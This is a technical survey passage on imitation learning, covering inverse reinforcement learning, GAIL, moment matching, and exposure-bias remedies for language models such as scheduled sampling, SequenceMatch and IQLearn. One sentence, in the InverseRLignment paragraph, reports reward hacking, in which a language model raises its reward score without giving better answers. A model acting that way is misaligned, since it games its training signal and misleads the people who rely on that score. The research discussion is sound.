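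When outcomes are partly random, weighting whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward makes lucky outcomes more probable than they really are. Suppose one road is worth 1 point for certain, and a short cut is worth 3 points if it is clear and −3 if it is blocked, with equal chances. Weighting each outcome by its probability times $\exp(r)$ gives the road $e\approx2.7$ and the short cut $\tfrac12(e^3+e^{-3})\approx10.1$. The model then takes the short cut 79% of the time and finds it clear on 99.8% of those trips. No driver could achieve this, because the short cut is clear only half the time and drivers cannot change that.

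Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the entropy. The entropy of a trajectory distribution is the sum of two parts, one from the environment's transitions and one from the policy's choices. The second part is the *causal entropy*,

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{h=1}^{H}-\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)$$

which counts only randomness in the actions, given what the learner knows when it acts. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, including risky ones, so in a stochastic environment we should maximise only the causal entropy. The resulting policy follows from a recursion that runs backwards from the last step, with $V_{H+1}=0$:

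$$Q_h(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{h+1}(s')],\qquad V_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)},\qquad \pi_h(a\mid s)=e^{Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)}$$

The policy averages over chance before it exponentiates. The short cut's expected reward is 0, so the driver takes it 27% of the time.

This version has an even closer connection to cloning. Since $\log\pi_h=Q_h-V_h$, adding up the steps of an expert trajectory makes the intermediate values cancel on average:

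$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_\theta(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]$$

The left side is the behaviour-cloning objective. On the right, $V_1$ replaces $\log Z$, and its gradient is again an average over the learner's rollouts. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is therefore behaviour cloning restricted to policies that are close to optimal for some reward in the class.

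The restriction helps in states the expert never visits. If recordings of an expert driver contain no ditches, a cloned policy's behaviour in a ditch is arbitrary, whereas a policy computed from a reward for staying on the road steers out because returning to the road earns reward. How to get out depends on the environment's dynamics, so the learner needs either a model of them or interaction with the environment.

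### From reward learning to adversarial training

Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ exactly by dynamic programming, but that works only for small problems with known dynamics. *Guided cost learning*, as Finn and colleagues describe it, estimates $Z$ from rollouts of a policy $q$, giving each trajectory a weight to correct for how often $q$ produces it:

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

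This estimate varies least when $q$ is proportional to $\exp(r_\theta)$. The method therefore alternates between improving the reward with the current estimate and training $q$ for high reward and high entropy. The estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces a particular high-reward trajectory. A trajectory that $q$ produces once in a thousand rollouts will be missing from 90% of batches of 100. Mixing the expert's trajectories into the batch reduces this problem, since they usually have high reward.

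The procedure resembles a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. A GAN trains two models against each other: a generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Finn and colleagues prove that the two procedures are equivalent if the discriminator has the form

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))/Z}{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))/Z+q(\tau)}$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the generator's known probability for the trajectory. The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's classification loss is the estimate from guided cost learning. At that value, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the maximum-entropy gradient. For one common form of the generator's loss, the average of $\log(1-D_\theta)-\log D_\theta$, we can check the remaining part in one line:

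$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log q(\tau)-r_\theta(\tau)+\log Z\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)$$

The reward model thus minimises forward KL from the expert, and the policy minimises reverse KL to the reward model. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a flexible reward can be high on both sides. A policy with only one mode can then learn to pass on one side, whereas the same policy trained by cloning would steer towards the middle.

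Finn and colleagues consider this a reason to use adversarial training even when the learner's probabilities are available and its likelihood could be maximized directly. A flexible reward is generally easier to design than an equally flexible policy, and adversarial training produces samples that look real, though they vary less. Their own contribution is the proof, and they support the practical claim with earlier results from inverse reinforcement learning.

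### GAIL, step by step

Guided cost learning scores whole trajectories. *Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, trains its classifier on single pairs of state and action. Ho and Ermon start with a set of expert trajectories, a policy $\pi$ and a classifier $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the pairs of state and action.
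2. Adjust the classifier to give higher values to the learner's pairs and lower values to the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, optionally with a bonus for causal entropy.

Because the gradient estimates are noisy, step 3 uses TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The learner cannot query the expert, so it has to find out by trial and error which actions take it back to expert-like states.

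The careful driver that cannot recover spends 42% of its time in the ditch and the expert spends none, so the best classifier outputs 1 there, and the reward is 0. If the driver's steps on the road look like the expert's, each state-action pair on the road is 0.58 times as common in its driving as in the expert's. The classifier then outputs $0.58/1.58=0.37$, and the reward is $-\ln 0.37$, or about 1 point per step. The next policy update therefore favours leaving the ditch and avoiding it.

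Let $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_{\pi^*}$ be the occupancy measures of learner and expert, rescaled to add up to 1. The best classifier is $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi^*})$, and putting it into the classification objective gives

$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi^*}}[\log(1-D)]=2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi^*})-2\ln2$$

A policy that fools the best possible classifier thus minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures.

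Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using policies trained by reinforcement learning as experts. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. For six of the tasks, the table shows scores on a scale where 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the expert's.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% |
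| Hopper | 25 | 95% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% |
| Walker | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% |
| Ant | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59% | 108% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% |
| Reacher | 18 | 98% | 89% |

GAIL's advantage over cloning is by far the largest when there are few demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations on Hopper, cloning scored nearly as well. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, cloning was better with both 4 and 18 demonstrations. The arm cannot fall over, so small errors may do less damage. With four demonstrations, a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to 28%, still well below cloning's.

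On the five walking and running tasks, each figure comes from one trained policy that Ho and Ermon ran 50 times, so individual figures are noisy. For example, cloning on Walker scored 89% with 11 demonstrations but 19% with 18. Block and colleagues later found that the performance of cloned Walker policies varied widely between consecutive checkpoints, which may explain part of this difference. But with the fewest demonstrations tested on each task, GAIL's advantage is too large and too consistent across the five tasks to be due to this kind of noise.

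### Variants by divergence and by moment

GAIL is based on a general result about inverse reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon show that learning an unrestricted reward and then optimising a policy for it, with an entropy bonus, reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match at each state-action pair. With finite data, an exact match would be a mistake because the learner could never visit a pair missing from the recordings. Practical methods therefore penalise or restrict the reward, and the choice of penalty determines which difference between learner and expert they minimise.

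| Method | What it compares | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions in the expert's states | Forward KL |
| Feature matching | Expected feature totals | Euclidean distance |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures | Jensen–Shannon |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Occupancy measures | Reverse KL |
| InfoGAIL | Occupancy measures | Wasserstein distance |

Ke and colleagues treat several of these methods as f-divergence minimization. Cloning corresponds to forward KL, GAIL to Jensen–Shannon divergence, and DAgger to total variation. In their experiments, both cloning and GAIL often interpolated between modes, which supports the paper's case for reverse KL.

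*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* concluded that matching the states the expert visits contributes most to inverse reinforcement learning's advantage over behavioral cloning in simulated control. The direction of the KL divergence therefore seems to matter less than the states on which the method evaluates the learner.

According to *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), InfoGAIL replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, the largest possible difference between the expert's and learner's averages of a function whose slope is at most 1. The change matters for continuous actions. If the expert always steers at 0.2000 and the learner always at 0.2001, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, as the Hellinger distance was, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0001 and shrinks as the learner's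 steering approaches the expert's.

*Of Moments and Matching* sorts methods by the functions whose averages, or moments, they match. Let $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and policy $\pi$ does everything after that. We can write the gap in reward in three exactly equal ways:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)&=\sum_h\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r(s_h,a_h)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r(s_h,a_h)]\Big)\\&=\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}Q^{\pi^*}_h(s_h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}Q^{\pi^*}_h(s_h,a)\Big]\\&=\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}Q^{\hat\pi}_h(s_h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}Q^{\hat\pi}_h(s_h,a)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

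The true reward and values are unknown, so a learner tries to make the difference small for every candidate function in some class. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest remaining difference per step, with all functions scaled to the same range.

| Functions to match | What the learner needs | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Recordings and its own rollouts | $H\varepsilon$ | GAIL |
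| The expert's values | Expert actions in the learner's states | $\mu H\varepsilon$ | DAgger |
| The learner's values | Recordings only | $H^2\varepsilon$ | Behaviour cloning |

The $\varepsilon$ in each row is a different quantity. For the careful driver, it is 42% in the first row and 0.1% in the last. In the first row, $H\varepsilon$ is 502 points, which is exactly what this driver loses. Matching rewards makes the time in the ditch an error that training can reduce, though it does not improve the driver by itself.

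### What adversarial training costs

GAIL's largest practical drawback is how much interaction with the environment it needs. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. For a car that makes 20 decisions a second, 25 million steps would take about two weeks of continuous driving. Cloning needs no interaction. GAIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it took about as much interaction as training the experts on the true reward. Starting from a cloned policy should help, as Ho and Ermon suggest, and later versions reuse old rollouts instead of discarding them after each update.

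Training can also be unstable, since the policy is trained on a reward that changes with every classifier update. With the original generator loss, a classifier that easily separates learner from expert gives the learner almost no signal about how to improve. Finn and colleagues expect their special discriminator to be more stable, because its optimal reward depends only on the expert and so stays the same as the policy changes.

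The learner may also drop some of the expert's behaviours, because it receives rewards only for behaviours it tries in its own rollouts.

The learned reward is often of little use outside the original training run. If GAIL succeeds, the classifier outputs ½ everywhere the learner goes, and the reward is a constant 0.69. Finn and colleagues note that GAIL's classifier has to account for both the reward and the policy's own probabilities, so nobody can separate the two afterwards. GAIL therefore keeps only the policy.

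*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a usable reward. Its classifier is a version of Finn and colleagues' discriminator for a single step,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $D$ is now the probability that the pair came from the expert. The policy's reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus. At the optimum, however, $f$ measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and this depends on the dynamics. In a maze, for example, $f$ is high for turning left at a junction because the exit lies that way, and it gives bad advice if someone moves a wall. The method therefore splits $f$ into a reward for the state and a *shaping* term, which accounts for progress towards reward and does not change the best policy.

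No algorithm removes all the ambiguity about the reward. Gleave and Toyer note that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations but imply different behaviour in states the expert never visited. For example, a reward learned from drives on dry roads may be no guide to driving on ice.

### When the expert's values are simpler than its policy

Some of an expert's behaviour is often irrelevant to the reward. Suppose a driver passes 1,000 junctions, each with two equally good lanes, and always uses the same lane at a given junction. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of lane habits, and a learner that copies the driver has to represent the driver's set. The value of each action is the same whichever set the driver has.

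Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner can take advantage of this if it may question the expert. They assume only that the learner's class of value functions contains the expert's values $Q^{\pi^*}$. Their algorithm, OVI, never observes a reward. Like the Forward algorithm, it trains the policy one step at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states they reach.
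2. Find the value function under which the expert's answers beat the current policy's choices by the most.
3. Shift the policy towards actions with high value under that function, and return to step 2.
4. After many repetitions, average the policies, and move on to the next step of the task.

This matches the expert's values in the learner's states, the second row of the moments table. Since the true value function is one of the candidates, a policy that does well against all of them does well on the true reward. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, the basic version needs many questions, in proportion to $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, even when the total reward does not grow with the horizon. One variant reduces this to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$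 but needs as many rollouts as before.

Viano and colleagues construct problems with two steps, about $X$ states and only two candidate value functions, in which every method that learns only from recordings of the expert still needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ trajectories. A learner that imitates values may reach states the expert did not, where the recordings offer no guidance. This does no harm if the learner can query the expert in those states.

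They tested the idea on four small control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had the same depth but between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of expert labels. Each result averages 50 training runs. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, but OVI still did well with two units per layer. An offline value-based method deteriorated faster than OVI, most clearly on the balancing task CartPole and the swinging task Acrobot. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover.

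In another test on an artificial problem, OVI reached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger, but the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's did not shrink. Matching the reward without matching the trajectories is an advantage if reward is all we want, but it may lose anything the reward leaves out, such as a driver's style.

OVI queries the expert, which GAIL does not, so these results do not explain GAIL's success. Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner may need on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ rounds of interaction in a two-step problem, even if it knows the exact reward function and can query the expert. This limit, which applies to reward matching, arises because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead there.

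### When checking is easier than generating

Developers of language models often collect pairs of responses with a label for the better one, fit a reward model to the labels, and then train the language model on that reward by reinforcement learning. They could instead fit the language model to the labels directly by maximum likelihood, as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does. Using a reward model and reinforcement learning tends to work better, even though neither the reward model nor sampling from the language model can add information about human preferences.

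Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first prove that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model produces the same policy as training directly. The conditions are that the reward models are exactly the functions $\sum_h\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ for policies in the class, and that both stages reach their optimum. For imitation, they similarly prove that a variant of SPIN, a method that contrasts expert responses with the model's own, has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning. The updates match because the contribution of the model's own samples, which is the second term of the cloning gradient, averages to zero.

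In practice, the online route did better. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to write summaries, using DPO as the optimiser for both routes. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same labels, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online model's summaries. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO. The online version also did better on the original measure, which combines likelihood with closeness to the starting model.

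Their tests counted against several explanations. Nearly tripling the training set barely changed the result, although more prompts should have helped if extra samples merely made the optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted on data from a single model, where it should have disappeared if reward models benefited only from more varied data. However, they found that a reward model scoring the whole response predicted held-out preferences better than one built from token probabilities, even though both started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same labels. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries.

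They favor the explanation that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, we can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy fitted to the same labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that maximizing likelihood directly would find the same policy if we could restrict the search to those policies, much as causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning restricts behavioral cloning. Nobody has a convenient way to impose this restriction directly.

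The evidence comes mainly from one summarisation task, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. The explanation may not account for GAIL's results, because GAIL's classifier and policy had the same architecture and its learner could improve simply by practising recovering from its mistakes. A language model has less opportunity to recover because it cannot delete a token.

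The limit that Viano and colleagues prove for known rewards does not undermine this explanation. Their hard problems depend on the effects of actions being unknown, whereas in language modeling these effects are always known, since each token is added to the end of the text. Searching through the enormous number of possible responses is still hard, but Viano and colleagues show that value functions can help with this too. When the learner can represent the expert's values and query the expert, OVI updates one token at a time instead of searching over complete chains of reasoning, which takes exponentially less computation than earlier reward-based methods with guarantees.

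## Training sequence models on their own output

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the true tokens before it, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this difference *exposure bias*. It is the same as covariate shift in imitation learning, and training on true prefixes, often called *teacher forcing*, is behaviour cloning.

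Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is", and the training text goes on "Canberra, an inland city". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 5%, it will sometimes write that instead, and the natural continuation is then "a large port on the east coast". The model may be continuing as a person would who had already written "Sydney". In that case its later predictions are as good as ever, and the harm comes from the one wrong token. But the false sentence may also be so unlike the training text that later predictions get worse, and the model starts to repeat itself or produce more false statements. Only this second effect is exposure bias in the strict sense. Training on its own prefixes could make the model more reliable after a mistake, but to learn to write "Sydney, or rather Canberra", it also needs a signal that favours the correction.

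### Scheduled sampling

The best-known early remedy is *scheduled sampling*, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Go through a training text token by token.
2. Before each prediction, toss a biased coin. With probability $\epsilon$, give the model the true previous token. Otherwise, give it a token sampled from its own prediction.
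3. Either way, train the model to predict the token that comes next in the training text.
4. Lower $\epsilon$ gradually, starting from 1.

The procedure resembles DAgger, but it has no expert to supply the next token after the altered prefix, so it reuses the recorded token. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training text reads "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", its next target is "walk" again.

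Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Consider texts of two tokens, of which 80% are "thank you" and 20% are "good morning". When the first token comes from the model, it has no connection with the text that supplies the second. The model therefore learns to predict the second token from its overall frequency, or marginal. Bengio and colleagues did not pass gradients back through the sampling step, so the first token still learns its correct frequencies. After a first token $z$, the best prediction for the second is then

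$$\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid x_1=z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

| Share of true tokens, $\epsilon$ | "you" after "thank" | "morning" after "good" | Mixed-up texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 16% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 32% |

At $\epsilon=0$, the true distribution has infinite loss, because the training target is "morning" after "thank" 16% of the time and the true distribution never produces that pair. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes models towards learning which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the prefix.

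In practice, the method still improved image captioning. It raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning competition with it. Huszár suspects that training stopped before the flaw in the objective could harm the results. When Bengio and colleagues fed the model only its own tokens throughout training, BLEU-4 dropped to 11.2. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning from the output of a barely trained model, but according to Huszár's analysis, even perfect optimisation would give poor results.

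Some of the benefit may be unrelated to exposure bias. Replacing true tokens with uniformly random ones produced about half the improvement on CIDEr, another caption score, and about a fifth of it on BLEU-4. Random tokens are not the model's own mistakes, so they probably helped by making the model rely less on any single word.

### Rewarding complete sequences

If the recorded next token is the wrong target for an altered prefix, training can instead let the model finish the sequence and score the result. Ranzato and colleagues do this with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The model samples a sentence and receives a reward $r$, such as the sentence's BLEU score. Training then makes each sampled token more likely if $r$ exceeds the reward expected at that point, and less likely if $r$ falls short.

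A model that starts by choosing at random among some 10,000 words almost never earns a useful reward. *MIXER* therefore begins with ordinary likelihood training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three tokens of each sentence and extends it a few tokens at a time to the whole sentence. Training with REINFORCE alone made no progress in the MIXER experiments.

| Task (measure) | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
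|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER changes both the training prefixes and the objective, so its gains do not isolate the effect of exposure bias. A summariser trained for ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for one trained by maximum likelihood. Part of its advantage on ROUGE therefore came from fitting that measure.

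*Professor forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) runs a recurrent network twice, once on true text and once on its own output, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two runs by the network's internal activity. The network learns to predict the true text and to fool the classifier, so it needs no external score. Because the likelihood term always uses true prefixes, the method avoids scheduled sampling's mismatched targets. Training took three times as long. On a standard text corpus, the loss per character improved only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits, and a word-level model did not improve at all. Lamb and colleagues suggest that long-range dependencies matter more for characters, where sequences are longer.

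### Text GANs and the temperature test

Adversarial text generation drops the likelihood term or uses it only for pretraining. In *SeqGAN*, a discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote a complete sentence, and the generator receives that estimate as its reward. Gradients cannot flow from the discriminator into the generator because sampling a token is a discrete choice, so SeqGAN trains the generator with REINFORCE. It scores an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the discriminator's estimates.

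Early papers reported better samples than maximum likelihood produced, but they measured only quality, not variety. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a generator can score perfectly on quality measures by repeating one good sentence. They compared models over a range of *temperatures*. Dividing a model's logits (its scores before the softmax) by a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on likely tokens, which usually improves quality and reduces variety. The table gives results on news text, with the maximum-likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8.

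| Source | BLEU-5 (quality, higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (sameness, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both measures. A single temperature isn't enough to rank it against SeqGAN, but across the full range of temperatures, Caccia and colleagues found that likelihood models did better than every GAN on this text. The comparison favored the GANs, because they gave their own GAN, which combined the best published techniques, 300 rounds of tuning and the likelihood model a sixth as many. The best versions of this GAN used a very low learning rate and long likelihood pretraining, so they had barely moved from the likelihood solution.

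BLEU is a poor guide to quality, as LeakGAN's higher score than human text in its row suggests, but measures based on separate language models gave the same ranking. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes a later system that narrowed the gap considerably. It was slightly better than maximum likelihood at keeping a whole text consistent, but worse at local consistency. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm on these tasks than the difficulty of adversarial training, though this comparison does not show that exposure bias is small.

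### Changing the loss instead of the prefixes

Other researchers kept likelihood training but added a penalty for unwanted tokens. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) addresses repetition. When the paper's likelihood-trained model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The *unlikelihood* loss adds $-\log(1-p(c))$ for each unwanted token $c$. The penalty is 0.5 nats for a repeat with probability 0.4 and 2.3 nats for one with probability 0.9.

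In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are words that have already appeared in the true prefix, so training still never uses the model's own text. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and is penalised for repeated phrases in it. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced repetition. Because the penalty relies on a program to detect repeats, it needs no expert but does nothing about false statements or incoherence.

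Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective for repetition, since models also repeat when given prefixes from real text. On these prefixes, the model's top choice was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was a repeat 49% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model's top choice would tend to be a common word, which is more likely to have appeared already. Some of the repetition comes from always picking the top token.

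Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, blame forward KL for making the model cover even faulty training texts. Their loss, *TaiLr*, approximates total variation by multiplying each token's log-likelihood by a weight

$$\frac{p}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the token. At $\gamma=0$ the weight is always 1, which is maximum likelihood. At $\gamma=0.1$, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91 and one with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. The model thus mostly ignores tokens it finds very surprising. That helps if they are errors in the data, but rare facts are surprising too. Ji and colleagues report better translations, summaries and stories than other modified likelihood losses gave. TaiLr trains only on true prefixes, so if it reduces errors in generation, it does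 so by making the first mistake rarer.

### SequenceMatch and the backspace key

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, return to the idea of matching occupancy measures, but without GAIL's discriminator. They use a spare degree of freedom in the softmax. A language model computes a logit $\ell(a\mid s)$ for each token, and its log-probability is $\ell(a\mid s)-V(s)$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(a\mid s)}$. Adding a constant to every logit in a state changes no probability, so $V(s)$ is free to carry other information. SequenceMatch treats the logits as the values $Q$ of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each token then has an implied reward, $r(s,a)=\ell(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text after the token and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the entropy weight set to 1, training maximises

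$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $\rho$ is an equal mixture of training texts and the model's own texts, and the function $\phi$ determines the divergence. If $\phi(r)=r$, the objective is ordinary log-likelihood with later tokens discounted. The values cancel along each text, so the second average is the same for any source of text, and computing it on the training data leaves $\ell(a\mid s)-V(s)$. A curved $\phi$ gives other divergences. Cundy and Ermon choose a version of the $\chi^2$ divergence that compares the model with an even mixture of model and data, which keeps it finite.

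They motivate the change with a chain of $n$ tokens in which the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and any error takes the text outside the data for good. The KL divergence is about $n\varepsilon$, while the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. They take this as a sign that KL is a poor measure of generation. But the forward KL here is the negative log of the chance of an error-free run, so it ranks models correctly, as it did with the simulated drivers. Their other argument is stronger: likelihood training doesn't teach the model how to continue after an error.

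Even a good objective can't help much if the model can't recover from errors. The state is the entire text so far, so a text with one wrong token stays outside the data however well it continues. Cundy and Ermon therefore add a *backspace* action that deletes the last token. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model can delete "Sydney" and try again. Human training texts contain no backspaces, so the model has to learn to use them from its own samples. A backspace also departs from the data, but only briefly, whereas every further token after an error adds to the mismatch in occupancy.

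A masking scheme lets a transformer train with backspaces without extra computation per update, although sampling from the model still takes time. Cundy and Ermon report better results than maximum likelihood in text generation and arithmetic.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for fine-tuning

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same theory without a backspace and, in their main method, without any samples from the model. Their version of *IQLearn*, the algorithm behind SequenceMatch, minimises

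$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is supervised fine-tuning. The squared term penalises large implied rewards. It also contains the value of the next state, so the loss at each token depends on what can follow.

Suppose the word A allows one ending and the word B allows three. An entropy bonus at each token favours choosing A and B equally often. If the squared term is zero on every path and $\gamma=1$, then $v(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of endings still available, so the model chooses A 25% of the time and B 75%, and all four texts are equally likely. The penalty thus encourages variety among complete texts. Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that this kind of entropy gives a better compromise between accuracy and variety than entropy per token.

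They fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model, on summarisation, translation and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

- *Accuracy.* IQLearn was slightly better than maximum likelihood on all the tasks, and most clearly on mathematics. With PaLM 2, likelihood training still did as well in part of the range where accuracy was lower. The models were weak by current standards: even the largest T5 solved only about 30% of the GSM8K problems with a calculator.
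- *Diversity.* The T5 models' outputs resembled one another less after IQLearn than after likelihood training. Adding an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood also increased variety but reduced accuracy sharply.
- *Overfitting.* On the smallest subsets of a summarisation dataset, likelihood-trained models got worse with continued training. IQLearn models did not.
- *Cost.* An update of the smallest T5 took 196 milliseconds with IQLearn and 189 with maximum likelihood. For the largest, the times were 1,355 and 1,031. Generating a batch of samples would have added 443 and 1,823 milliseconds.

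GAIL was harder to use. On T5 it had to start from a likelihood-trained model, and on PaLM 2 it was very difficult to stabilise. A language model can end its text at any point, so it learns to stop immediately if the discriminator's rewards are negative, and to keep generating until the length limit if they are positive.

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) also train a discriminator on complete responses, which lets them minimise reverse KL from demonstrations. They warn that a reward model built naively from demonstrations is vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the language model raises its score without giving better answers.

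The model in the main IQLearn experiments was not trained on its own output, so practice on its own mistakes can't explain the results. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added the model's own samples to training, accuracy on GSM8K barely rose, though variety increased considerably. They tested a possible reason for the small accuracy gain in a toy problem where the agent sometimes slips off its path. When the agent could get back, training on its own runs raised the success rate by over 11%. When it could not, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case, since the model cannot return to the exact state it left.

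### How much do errors accumulate?

Early measurements disagree, partly because they define error accumulation differently. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) compared the quality, diversity and consistency of what language models write after different prefixes. Generating from their own text reduced performance, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the prefix got longer. The models also tended to return to reasonable text after a bad prefix.

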